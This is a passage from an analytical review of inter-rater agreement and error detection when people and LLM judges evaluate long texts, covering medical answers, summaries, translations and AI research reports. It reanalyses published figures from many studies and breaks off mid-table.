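| Actual agreement | 83% | 94% | 81% | 65% |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Kappa adjusted for prevalence | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

On these assumptions, rating by sentence didn't improve agreement on correctness. Random labelling would have raised Randolph's kappa from 0.66 to 0.87, a bigger increase than the researchers observed. Agreement on relevance still falls after the adjustment, but by much less.

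Because the published figures are rounded, the estimate of 0.07 could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.2. The estimates also depend on assumptions about neutral ratings. If a neutral rating counted as half a point in the averages, and all the less favourable ratings were neutral, the adjusted kappa for correctness would be about 0.53 for whole answers and 0.46 for single sentences. Both are much higher, but the sentence format still has no advantage.

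About 3.3% of the combined verdicts were "incorrect", and pairs of raters disagreed on 6% of answers. These figures imply that when one physician's ratings made an answer fail, a second physician's did the same only about one time in ten. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost never to one time in four.

The answers contained so few apparent errors that the study could hardly test whether judging sentences helps physicians find the same errors, and the results don't show that the physicians read carelessly. Physicians can agree well beyond chance when more answers are wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged answers from five models, two of which were right less than 20% of the time. Raw agreement averaged 84%, ten points lower than in the combined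 sentence ratings, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.61.

Agreement on single statements also looks lower when the measure accounts for prevalence. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had medical experts check AI answers to 200 questions, half of them from the collection of patient questions that Bologna and colleagues used. Pairs of experts judged whether 972 individual statements were factually correct, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51.

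### Why did the physicians' answers score lower as wholes?

The two formats also ranked the sources of the answers differently on correctness:

| Answers written by | Average length | Whole-answer rating | Rating by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 106 tokens | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 tokens | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 170 tokens | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The physicians' answers were the dataset's reference answers, which a team of doctors had curated, so 0.99 is probably closer to the truth than 0.78, at least if correctness means the absence of false statements. The study comes no closer than this to measuring accuracy, because it had no planted errors or independent verdicts.

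Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters mistook length for content, or preferred the way the models presented information. Judging one sentence at a time may have helped the raters separate accuracy from elaboration. That would fit Wu and Aji's experiment, in which experts rated longer answers as more accurate than shorter ones even when both were correct.

Length alone doesn't explain the ratings well, however. GPT-4's answers were 18 tokens (about 14 words) longer than the physicians', but their whole-answer rating was 0.14 higher. Llama's answers were 46 tokens longer than GPT-4's but rated only 0.01 higher. Either the first few extra words mattered far more than the rest, or something else about the physicians' answers, possibly their style, lowered their ratings. Comparing longer and shorter answers from the same source would be a better test of length, but the study didn't report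 that comparison.

Raters may also have marked the physicians' answers down for being incomplete. On ringworm, for example, the physicians covered the cause, the rash, how it spreads and the usual treatment in four sentences. Llama added when symptoms appear and how to prevent the infection from spreading. A rater who thinks a good answer needs those details could give the shorter one a lower score without finding anything false in it.

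The written definition of relevance included completeness and the definition of correctness didn't, but raters don't always judge such criteria separately. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers marked more factual errors in answers that were merely off-topic. The physicians' answers had the lowest relevance ratings in both formats, at 0.70 against 0.91 and 0.94 when rated whole, and 0.64 against 0.79 and 0.74 when rated by sentence, so the whole-answer format doesn't fully explain the raters' dissatisfaction with them.

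If incompleteness explains the lower score, the physicians might have made a reasonable judgment but recorded it under the wrong heading. An answer about a drug could contain five true sentences but omit a dangerous interaction. Physicians rating each sentence would find no errors, so only a rating of the whole answer could reflect the omission.

The sentence format may have its own length bias. If the published averages use the combined verdicts, a three-sentence answer has three chances to fail on correctness, while a longer one has up to six. If a rater has a 1% chance of marking each sentence incorrect, 97% of three-sentence answers would pass but only 94% of six-sentence ones. This could explain part of Llama's lower score.

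Asking about missing content separately would help distinguish these explanations, but the question needs to be specific. Physicians in the study by Singhal and colleagues agreed least about whether an answer omitted important content and whether it included unnecessary content. Kim, Sohn and colleagues instead gave their experts a list of statements that a good answer must include and asked whether each one was present. Alpha for those judgments was 0.74, higher than for factual correctness.

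### Do physicians disagree more about longer answers?

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) tested more directly whether agreement changes with length, which comparing two rating formats doesn't show. It used 29,511 cases from a large medical benchmark, each pairing an AI response with one criterion. Two or more physicians judged whether the response met the criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

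Longer responses didn't produce significantly more disagreement (p = 0.34). By a rough calculation from the published estimate, lengthening a response by one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale) would raise disagreement from 22.5% to about 23.3% (95% confidence interval roughly 22% to 25%). The analysis assumes a steady trend, so it could miss a sharp drop in agreement among the longest responses.

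Disagreement depended far more on whether the question was clear and complete. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference, with a disagreement rate of 13.4%.

The narrow criteria may have limited the effect of length on these physicians' ratings. Someone checking whether a response recommends emergency care can look for that advice and ignore the rest. The data also measure only agreement, so physicians could be overlooking the same errors in longer responses.

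An older study, *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (Hosseini, Sin and colleagues, 2024), found very low agreement on even shorter answers. It asked models for "long-form" answers of at most three sentences. Two doctors compared each pair of answers, choosing one answer, a tie or "neither". The study used four batches of 100 questions, each with a different pair of models.

The doctors agreed 36% to 49% of the time on which answer was more correct, against 25% to 42% expected by chance (kappa 0.07 to 0.27). They agreed at least 92% of the time on whether either answer was biased against a demographic group, but chance would have produced 90% to 95% agreement.

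The answers were limited to three sentences, so the amount of reading can hardly explain the disagreement. The comparison format probably contributed more, because doctors had to decide whether a small difference was enough to pick a winner. Across all the criteria for comparing answers, they disagreed in 1,239 of 2,400 judgments but chose opposite answers in only 138. In the other 1,101, at least one doctor picked a tie or "neither".

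## Raters judging the faithfulness of long summaries

The advice to rate long texts in parts comes mainly from *LongEval*, which tested it on summaries of about 200 words. The raters checked each summary against a source 15 to 25 times as long. Their scores were closer together when they judged one clause at a time, but much of that difference probably comes from averaging and from the choice of rating scale. The closer scores don't show that raters found more errors.

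### Rating whole summaries and single clauses

The researchers first surveyed 162 papers, published from 2018 to 2022, that tested systems on summaries averaging at least 150 words. In 73% of the papers, nobody rated long summaries. Of the 44 papers that used human raters, 33 had more than one rater per summary, but only 12 reported how well the raters agreed. In most of the 44, raters gave one judgment of the whole summary.

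The researchers then collected both kinds of rating for 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers, some written by people and some by AI models. Three raters scored each summary as a whole. Three raters also marked every clause as supported by the source or not, which gave the summary a score of

F = (1/n) × Σ F_c

where n is the number of clauses and F_c is 1 if the source supports clause c and 0 if it doesn't. A summary with 17 supported clauses out of 20 scores 0.85, or 85 on a 100-point scale. The table shows the average standard deviation between raters on that scale:

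| | Whole summary | By clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

For the last row, the researchers stopped the AI models from copying six-word sequences from the source. Rating only a random half of the clauses kept the summaries in mostly the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order).

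### How much of the gain comes from averaging?

The two methods used different scales. For stories, the whole-summary raters chose a number from 1 to 100, which leaves plenty of room for raters to use the scale differently. For biomedical papers, they chose from 0 to 5, so each step is worth 20 points out of 100. If two raters give a summary 4 and the third gives it 5, the standard deviation is 9 to 12 points, depending on the formula. The observed 11.8 may therefore reflect little more than one rater differing from the others by one step.

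Different people also rated the clauses and the whole summaries. The whole-summary scores for stories came from an earlier project, and the researchers hired three new people to score the whole biomedical summaries because judging clauses might have influenced the original group. The clause raters probably spent longer on each summary too. The instructions for scoring whole biomedical summaries suggested spending five minutes on each, after 15 minutes reading the source. In a later test, clause raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause, or about 15 minutes for a summary with 22 clauses.

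Averaging many yes-or-no judgments also lowers the spread by itself, as the simple probability model predicts. Suppose three raters each mark 22 clauses at random, calling 70% of them supported. A single rater's score would typically be off by

100 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 22) ≈ 10 points

and the average standard deviation among the three would be about 7 to 9 points. The clause raters' actual figures were 6.8 to 9.3. (The number of clauses is an estimate, based on the researchers' remark that a 24-word summary has two or three.)

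Raters who judged individual clauses agreed more often than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 for stories and 0.53 for biomedical papers. The standard deviation alone isn't enough to show this, and the study has no equivalent kappa for whole summaries.

Pairs of raters disagreed on about 12% of story clauses and 17% of biomedical ones. If those disagreements were independent across 22 clauses, the standard deviation would be only 4 to 6 points. The observed values were higher, which suggests that some raters were stricter than others, or that raters disagreed about several related clauses at once.

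In the test with fewer clauses, using half of them increased the standard deviation by 30% to 40%, close to the 41% expected if the standard deviation were entirely due to random error. Each rater's half was a different random selection, which also adds to the spread. With 30% of the clauses or fewer, the clause method had a larger standard deviation on biomedical papers than the whole-summary method. So part of the clause method's apparent advantage depends on how many judgments are averaged.

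Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, measured the effect of averaging directly. Six experts judged sentences from 90 AI-written summaries of scientific papers, with three experts per summary. Each expert saw the same three sentences from a summary, along with two short passages from the source for each sentence. The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the separate judgments and again after averaging each expert's three judgments:

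| | Single sentences | Average of three sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the preprint server arXiv | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Alpha rose in both cases because averaging made the scores more reliable. The experts' individual judgments were unchanged, so the increase does not reflect more careful reading.

Bishop and colleagues also calculated alpha for the averaged clause ratings of biomedical summaries in *LongEval*. It was only 0.61, perhaps because those raters had to search the whole paper instead of receiving two passages. However, the summaries also came from different models, and highlighting relevant sentences in the source didn't improve agreement in *LongEval* (kappa was 0.64 with highlights and 0.71 without). Preselecting passages can also lead raters to agree on a wrong rating, because they may all reject a correct sentence if the passage that supports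 it is missing.

### Narrower intervals and the same ranking

Clause ratings also gave narrower confidence intervals for each system's average score. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the raters for each summary while keeping the summaries fixed. The intervals therefore show how much the results depend on who did the rating, so any method that reduces the spread between raters will narrow them. They don't include the uncertainty from testing only a small sample of summaries.

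The intervals for correlations are more informative. On biomedical papers, the uncertainty in the correlation between human scores and automatic metrics averaged 0.15 with clause ratings and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. Compressing every score towards the average wouldn't change a correlation, so the clause scores must have contained less noise relative to the differences between summaries. This helps when comparing metrics, but the intervals will also be narrow if raters all overlook the same errors.

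Both methods ranked the human-written summaries first and put the two AI models in the same order, for stories and for biomedical papers with restricted copying. This suggests that the methods measure something related, but with only three sources to rank, two unrelated methods would produce the same order one time in six. The matching rankings don't show that clause ratings are more accurate, and they suggest that the quicker method would have been enough for someone who only wanted to know which system was best.

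The physicians' ratings in the study by Bologna and colleagues limit the advice further, since judging single sentences lowered their agreement on relevance.

### Errors that a whole-summary rating can hide

*LongEval* measured accuracy only for single clauses. The researchers altered 50 clauses in human-written story summaries by swapping names or adding negations, adjusted the surrounding text to keep each summary consistent, and mixed in 50 unaltered clauses. Without highlights, raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly. These raters were freelancers who had scored at least 85% on a similar test, so ordinary raters would do worse. Crowd workers who took that test got 62% right, with a kappa of 0.15.

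Nobody rated the altered summaries as wholes, so the study doesn't show how many of the same errors people notice without being directed to a clause. The 0-to-5 scale would have measured this poorly anyway, because a rater could notice an error and still give the top score, which meant that "most or all of the summary is correct". A single error would also lower the clause average only slightly.

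Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked for missed errors in four existing collections of summaries, each with a single label of "faithful" or "unfaithful" per summary. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Five LLM judges rated every sentence separately, and the researchers combined the results in two ways:

- **Strict rule:** the summary passes only if every sentence does.
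- **Average:** the summary's score is the share of sentences that pass.

In two collections, the human labels correlated better with the average than with the strict rule for all five judges. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. This suggests that people often pass a summary that is mostly right. The evidence is indirect, because one false alarm by a judge fails a summary under the strict rule but barely changes the average. The researchers checked that the judges' error rates were low enough for their test to work, but the test assumes that errors in different sentences are independent.

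The manual review is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues took summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged a sentence, and a person checked those sentences against the source. Of the 78 sentences, 61 were unfaithful. Some of these errors were website boilerplate left in a news summary, which a rater might reasonably ignore, but others were invented details or wrong names.

Missed errors weren't more common in longer summaries across these collections, although they should have been if reading load caused them. All five judges flagged a sentence in 40% of the "faithful" summaries in the collection with the shortest texts (about two sentences on average) and in 7% of those in the collection with the longest (about eight). The collections also differed in their sources and labelling procedures, so this comparison can't rule out an effect of length.

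### Short summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI study, reports rater agreement for summaries of whole books but not for summaries of short passages. The model summarised passages of about 600 tokens, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. For the final test, two people read each of 40 recent books and rated several summaries of it. They agreed on which model-written summary was better nearly 80% of the time. This would be a kappa of about 0.6 if ties were impossible and each answer were equally likely.

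The summaries were short, with a limit of 384 tokens (roughly 290 words), while the books took more than 12 hours to read on average. Wu and colleagues told raters to judge how well a summary used its length, which should have reduced any preference for longer ones.

The study reports that agreement fell when raters found the text being summarised less coherent, though it gives no numbers. This happened in the later stages, where the input was a string of AI-written summaries instead of the book's own prose. The quality of the input seems to have affected agreement there, regardless of its length.

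*FABLES* (2024) asked people to judge summaries of books claim by claim, which took about 10 hours of work per book. For some of the claims, a second person who had read the same book also gave a judgment. The table compares their agreement with that of the clause raters in *LongEval*:

| | Length of source | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongEval*, biomedical papers | 3,100 words | 83% | 0.53 |
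| *LongEval*, stories | 5,200 words | 88% | 0.74 |
| *FABLES* | whole books | 91% | 0.62 |

Agreement on single claims shows no decline as the source grows to book length, at least among raters who have read it. Raw agreement is highest for books, but kappa is higher for stories. This difference is probably due to prevalence. The published numbers imply that raters would agree by chance on about 77% of the book claims and 54% of the story clauses.

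Raters who haven't read the whole source may do worse. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) suggests that people may have marked text as wrong when they couldn't quickly find the information in a long source.

### Stories of five, ten and twenty sentences

*The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023) reports rater agreement at three text lengths, though for story quality instead of faithfulness. Raters scored AI-written and human-written texts from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence, relevance to the title, logic and interest. One group of raters was crowd workers who had passed a screening test, and the other was university volunteers, mostly doctoral students. Three people rated each text.

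The researchers correlated each rater's scores with the average of the other two raters' scores. They also counted how often all three gave the same score, which would happen 4% of the time if they scored at random. The table averages the published figures over the five qualities:

| | 5 sentences | 10 sentences | About 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, crowd workers | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
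| Correlation, volunteers | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| All three agree, crowd workers | 23% | 20% | 14% |
| All three agree, volunteers | 25% | 12% | 11% |

The correlation between crowd workers' ratings fell with each increase in length for all five qualities. Volunteers' correlations were about equal on short and medium stories and lower on the longest texts, but nearly all of the drop in their exact matches came between short and medium. Raters in both groups agreed with one another least on the longest texts, even though the two groups rated different texts.

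However, each length came from a different dataset. The short texts were simple stories about everyday events, the medium ones were fiction written from online prompts, and the long ones were news articles. Raters may find it harder to agree on whether a news article is "interesting" or "logical", whatever its length.

The range of quality also differed across the three sets of texts, which affects correlations. On coherence, the crowd workers' average scores for the best and worst sources were 1.5 points apart for short stories, 2.0 for medium stories and 1.2 for news. The narrow range for news could explain part of its low correlation. But differences in range can't explain why crowd workers agreed less on medium stories than on short ones, because the wider range for medium stories should have raised the correlation.

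The long texts also varied in length. GPT-3's news articles averaged about 150 words, while those from the other systems and from journalists averaged 370 to 500. Xie and colleagues suggest that raters may have favoured GPT-3's articles partly because they were easier to read. If so, the three raters were responding to the same cue, which would have raised their agreement. The study shows that agreement can be lower on longer texts, but it can't separate the effect of length from that of genre, and it can't measure accuracy because the ratings had no right answers.

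### Recent studies of longer summaries

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how much people agree on summaries of different lengths. *LongNovel* (2026) could have made this comparison, since its summaries ran from about 900 to 1,500 words and covered novel excerpts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Two people checked 204 summaries for errors, but the paper pools all lengths into a single agreement figure of 0.902.

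The task was also easier than ordinary rating. Each person saw a summary with errors beside a version without them and compared both with the source. Raters could use the differences between the two versions to see where to look, but someone reading a single 1,000-word summary couldn't. *LOOMSUM* (2026), which tested summaries of long documents containing text and tables, also reports agreement by type of rating instead of by length. All three raters gave the same score 69% to 75% of the time.

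*LongNovel* does report accuracy by length for LLM judges, which labeled each summary without seeing its counterpart. From the shortest sources to the longest, balanced accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 78.5% to 74% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 78.5% to 83% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The figures for the longest sources are based on only 100 summaries and have margins of error of 7 to 9 points, so each of the three changes could be due to chance. The summaries also grew longer with their sources, so these results can't separate the effect of summary length from that of source length.

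## Translations judged by sentence and by document

People can judge the same translated article one sentence at a time or all at once, so the words and errors stay the same and only the amount of text per judgment changes. This makes translation a cleaner test of how length affects ratings than summaries, where the short and long examples are usually different texts.

A translator who sees only one sentence has less to read but also less context for working out what it means. Some experiments therefore add a third format, in which the translator scores each sentence with the whole document in view. Translators usually score adequacy (how much of the original meaning comes through) and fluency (how natural the translation sounds).

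### Did machines match human translators?

In 2018 a Microsoft team reported that its Chinese-to-English system had matched professional translators on news articles. Crowd workers had scored single sentences from both and found no significant difference. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, retested the claim with professional translators as raters. Four judged adequacy with the Chinese in view, and four judged fluency from the English alone. Each compared human and machine versions of 50 whole articles and 104 single sentences:

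| | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

On adequacy, the translators had no significant preference between single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human versions of whole documents.

The adequacy result for sentences comes from only two of the four translators. The researchers excluded the other two because some of their sentences came from articles they had also rated whole. The excluded translators chose the human version 98 times and the machine version 76 times. With them included, the four split almost evenly on sentences (184 for the human version, 179 for the machine version), so the shift between sentences and documents is smaller than the table suggests.

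Differences too small to detect in single sentences can also add up over a document. If each sentence independently had a 54% chance of being better in the human version, and raters chose the version with more of the better sentences, they would choose the human version for about 59% of eight-sentence documents. The documents here averaged roughly eight sentences, and the translators chose the human version in 58% of those on which they had a preference. Some of the document result may therefore come from small differences adding up rather than from errors that only context reveals.

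### Errors visible only across sentences

Context reveals some translation errors. A follow-up paper, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of an article about a festival in Hong Kong. The festival's Chinese name is the same in two consecutive sentences. The human translator wrote "2016 Ullam Cultural Festival" both times, but the machine wrote "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" and then "2016 Python Cultural Festival".

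A fluency rater who sees only the second English sentence has no reason to object, since a python festival could exist. A rater who sees both sentences can tell that at least one name is wrong, even without knowing Chinese. An adequacy rater could catch the mistake from the second sentence alone by checking the name against the original. The machine translation also places the festival in July, although the Chinese sentence gives no month. A bilingual rater could spot that addition without any context, but an English-only rater probably couldn't, with or without context.

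In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) found a similar inconsistency in the translation of a travel review of the Great Wall of China. The system translated "wall" with three different Portuguese words, for a fortification, a wall around a property and the wall of a room.

Such errors may not explain most of the difference between human and machine translations. In the follow-up, one bilingual researcher classified the errors in 150 sentences while referring to the full documents. Errors that depended on wider context, and fitted no other category, appeared in 12 machine-translated sentences and 6 human-translated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Incorrect words appeared in 85 machine-translated sentences and 51 human-translated ones. Most of the machine's extra errors were therefore inside individual sentences,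 yet translators who judged the adequacy of single sentences didn't significantly prefer the human version. They may have missed those errors, thought them minor, or needed the context to recognise that a word was wrong.

Judging whole documents doesn't always widen the gap between human and machine translation either. Läubli and colleagues also compared the machine with a second human translation, which an editor had revised heavily for fluency. Translators preferred the human version on adequacy by 47% to 35% when judging sentences and by 50% to 41% when judging documents. But they also cite the 2019 evaluation by WMT, an annual machine translation conference, in which the gap between human English-to-Czech translations and a leading system was largest when people rated whole documents.

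### How much translators agree

For adequacy, Läubli and colleagues report a kappa of 0.14 when raters judged sentences and 0.13 when they judged documents. Agreement therefore would not have shown which format separated human from machine translations on adequacy. For fluency, kappa was higher for documents (0.32) than for sentences (0.13).

Sheila Castilho, a translation researcher at Dublin City University, ran two studies mainly about agreement between raters. In the first, from 2020, four professional translators judged about 500 sentences one at a time in random order, and another 500 grouped into whole documents, giving each document a single score. Castilho added a fifth translator after one of the four reported being distracted.

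*Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project* (Castilho, 2021) reports mixed results. On one set of texts, agreement on fluency was higher for documents, but agreement on the better of two translations was higher for sentences. On the other set, some kappas for documents fell below zero. In one set, translators agreed 100% of the time on whether a document contained an error because they found at least one in every document, much as the claim-counting model predicts for long texts.

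Translators found whole documents harder and more tiring to judge than single sentences. On a scale where 6 meant "very easy", they rated spotting errors at an average of 5.2 for single sentences and 4.4 for documents. On another scale, where 1 meant "very tiring", the averages were 3.2 for single sentences and 1.8 for documents.

For the second study, Castilho (2021), in *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation*, hired eight professional translators to judge machine translations of 14 short English documents into Brazilian Portuguese. The documents contained 513 sentences and included news, a talk, book excerpts and product reviews. Four translators judged the sentences of one half in random order, while the other four scored each sentence with the full document in view and then gave the document a single score. The groups swapped formats for the other half. The table shows Krippendorff's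 alpha for each half:

| | Random sentences | Sentences in context | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.50 and 0.38 | 0.51 and 0.36 | 0.28 and 0.18 |
| Fluency | 0.46 and 0.26 | 0.27 and 0.29 | 0.07 and −0.19 |
| Better of two translations | 0.45 and 0.43 | 0.39 and 0.47 | −0.13 and 0.19 |

Agreement on sentences was similar with and without context, except for fluency in one half, but agreement on whole-document scores was much lower. The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because the same people had just scored the same translations sentence by sentence. But each whole-document figure covers only about seven documents, so one or two unusual ones could change it a lot.

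This time, translators found the work easier and less tiring with the document in view. Their average rating for spotting errors was 5.1 with context and 4.5 without. In the first study, condensing a document into one score may therefore have been more tiring than reading it. One translator said it was hard to decide how to weigh some excellent sentences against a few mistranslated key words. Three of the eight scored a document's adequacy or fluency from their overall impression, without rereading the text.

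### Unanimous and wrong

One of the texts was a speech by Michelle Obama at a girls' school in London. The system translated "Thank you so much" as "Muito obrigado", the form a man would use. All four translators who saw the sentence alone gave it the top score and marked no errors, though one commented that the right form depended on the speaker's gender. Translators who had the whole speech were able to find the error, although one didn't take all the context into account. The nearest sentence that clearly identified the speaker as female was 79 sentences earlier.

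The system also translated "We love you" as if Obama were addressing one person. Again, every rater who saw only the sentence gave it full marks. Those who saw the speech could find the problem, but their adequacy scores varied widely.

The translators who saw only the sentence agreed because none of them could see the error, and their judgment was reasonable given the information they had. Suppose three-quarters of raters notice such an error once they have the context. Accuracy on that sentence rises from zero to 75%, while the chance that two raters agree falls from 100% to 63%. Choosing the format with the highest agreement would therefore favor showing raters only the sentence, where they can't see the error.

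The near-zero alphas for whole documents could mean that only some translators noticed real errors, or that translators differed in how they reduced a text of mixed quality to one score, so lower agreement doesn't by itself show better judgment. Castilho recommends scoring sentences in context, which avoids both the mistakes caused by missing information and the low agreement of document scores.

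### Agreement on longer documents

Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2021) compared short documents with long ones, whereas Castilho had compared only rating formats. Their paper, *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs*, used nearly 27,000 document scores from the 2019 and 2020 WMT evaluations. In 2019, annotators scored segments (usually single sentences) one per screen and then saw the whole document. In 2020, they saw the whole document throughout, which made the task take 68% longer.

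The researchers counted two scores as agreeing if they were within 15 points on a 100-point scale. Kappa for document scores was 0.28 in 2019 and 0.33 in 2020. Kappa was higher, at 0.43 and 0.39, when they instead averaged each annotator's segment scores, as one would expect from averaging.

Agreement fell as documents grew longer in 2020, but in 2019 it levelled off for the longest documents and was higher than in 2020. Grundkiewicz and colleagues suggest that a "large wall of text" may have discouraged the 2019 annotators, who then gave safe, similar scores. The time they spent scoring a document also stopped rising beyond about 20 segments. If so, shallow judgment kept agreement high, but the evidence is indirect. The two years used different texts and systems, and there were no independent correct answers to check the scores against.

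### LLM judges flag fewer errors in longer texts

LLM judges show a clearer effect of length. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) of Amazon had models mark errors in translations from the 2024 WMT evaluation. They presented the same material as short segments, whole documents or groups of five documents, which averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens, including the source text. The judges flagged fewer errors in total when they received more text at once.

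The remedy was to give the judge the full source and translation but ask about one sentence at a time. The table compares this method with asking for all the errors at once, for two open models. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs of translation systems that the judge put in the same order as human annotators did. The error totals are estimates, calculated from the published running times and the number of errors flagged per second:

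| | Errors flagged, one document at a time | Errors flagged, five at a time | Ranking accuracy, one at a time | Ranking accuracy, five at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, all at once | 64,000 | 23,000 | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, by sentence | 120,000 | 116,000 | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, all at once | 73,000 | 37,000 | 82.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, by sentence | 148,000 | 142,000 | 85.0% | 86.6% |

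Grouping five documents cut the number of flagged errors by about half for DeepSeek and nearly two-thirds for Qwen. The totals barely changed with one sentence at a time.

The judges may have cut their lists short. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses for whole documents averaged about 300 tokens, while its responses for the separate segments added up to about 1,000. Domhan and Zhu note that 99% of ordinary chatbot replies are shorter than 516 tokens, so models may have learned to stop early.

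More flags don't necessarily mean more real errors. A version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on human annotations flagged fewer errors in segments and single documents but still ranked translation systems well. The human annotations covered short segments, which the researchers joined to make the answer key for longer texts, so the test barely measures inconsistencies between sentences. A model that judges sentence by sentence also can't penalise a translation for leaving out a whole sentence. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may cope better with long texts.

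### Has anyone tested this on people?

Nobody appears to have asked people to mark every error in the same translations, presented in pieces of increasing length. The closest study is *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026). Ten professional translators made 18,420 annotations of English-to-Korean translations, marking errors and scoring each segment out of 100. They saw each segment alone, in its own document, or in a mixed document made from different systems' translations.

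The average scores were 85.6, 86.1 and 86.9, which counted as equivalent under the researchers' test. The translators also marked about as many errors in the coherent documents as in the mixed ones. But when three raters compared matching passages, they correctly picked the coherent one as the work of a single translator 87% of the time. People could notice the inconsistency, but they had nowhere to record it on a form that asks for a score per segment. So scoring sentences in context, as Castilho recommends, can catch an error in a particular place, such as "obrigado", but may miss a general lack of consistency.

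Of the three conditions, coherent documents had the highest agreement when Kim and colleagues calculated alpha by document and the lowest when they calculated it by segment.

The experiment doesn't show whether people would miss errors as the LLM judges did, because the translators still worked through every document segment by segment. Their procedure was closer to the remedy in the Amazon study than to the condition that caused the judges to miss errors.

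## Experts checking claims in AI research reports

Someone checking an AI research report has to find the papers that would confirm or refute each claim, whereas a translator already has the original text. PhD students recruited by Huang and colleagues correctly judged only 60.8% of claims with known answers in reports on their own subjects. Their labels reached 90.9% accuracy after three more rounds in which AI models disputed them. The study didn't vary report length, so it can't show how much of the initial error came from length.

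### How the researchers built the test

The experts had all published as first authors and reviewed papers in their areas. Each expert chose two or three narrow subtopics that they had published on or knew well, and wrote six research questions. Three AI research systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, wrote reports on the questions. Each expert then kept the three reports they felt most confident checking, one from each system. The test set has 15 reports from five fields, including control theory and public health. At three reports per expert, this implies five experts.

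The experts checked about 40 claims per report. The researchers favoured claims central to a report's argument and oversampled those an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Experts could label a sentence "supported", "contradictory" (a reliable source refutes part of it) or "inconclusive" (the evidence is missing or conflicting).

Of the 621 claims, 143 (23%) were hidden tests. The researchers had confirmed that 23 of these were supported, and had made the other 120 by altering real sentences. For example, they changed one report's estimate of antibiotic resistance genes from about one per 1,000 soil bacteria to one in 300. In another sentence, they changed grit from "among the factors" associated with language learners' listening scores to the "primary factor". As published, both altered sentences also lack the originals' links to their sources, which would make them harder to check.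 The experts' pay, about $30 an hour, depended on passing the hidden tests.

### Is 60.8% better than guessing?

When Huang and colleagues score AI fact-checkers, they merge "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". If they scored the experts in the same way, these strategies would earn the following without any reading:

| Strategy | Accuracy on the hidden claims |
|---|---|
| Call every claim unsupported | 84% |
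| Pick one of the three labels at random | 61% |
| Call a random 27% of claims unsupported | 34% |
| Call every claim supported | 16% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 23 points higher than the experts did, and picking labels at random would have matched them. But the experts didn't know that 84% of the hidden claims were false. Excluding the altered sentences, only 27% of the test claims were unsupported according to the final labels. An expert who rejected 27% of the hidden claims at random would score 34%, so the real experts probably had considerable skill.

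The experts judged 87 claims correctly, which means they missed between 27% and 47% of the planted errors, despite reporting high confidence. If they accepted all 23 supported claims, they rejected 64 of the 120 altered ones (53%). If they accepted none, they rejected 87 (73%). Their balanced accuracy was at most 77%.

### Ruling on disputes

The researchers then used a procedure called audit-then-score. A model checks the claims. Where it disagrees with the current label, it gives evidence and a written argument. The expert compares this with the case for the existing label and changes the label only if the model's case is stronger. The next model challenges the revised labels. Experts knew that both they and the models could be wrong, but they didn't know how good the models were.

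The "four rounds" in some descriptions of the study are one unaided round and three audits. The time per claim below is calculated from the published share of expert time spent on each round:

| Round | Challenging model | Claims needing expert work | Time per claim, relative to unaided | Accuracy on the hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | – | 621 | 100% | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 55% | 80.4% |
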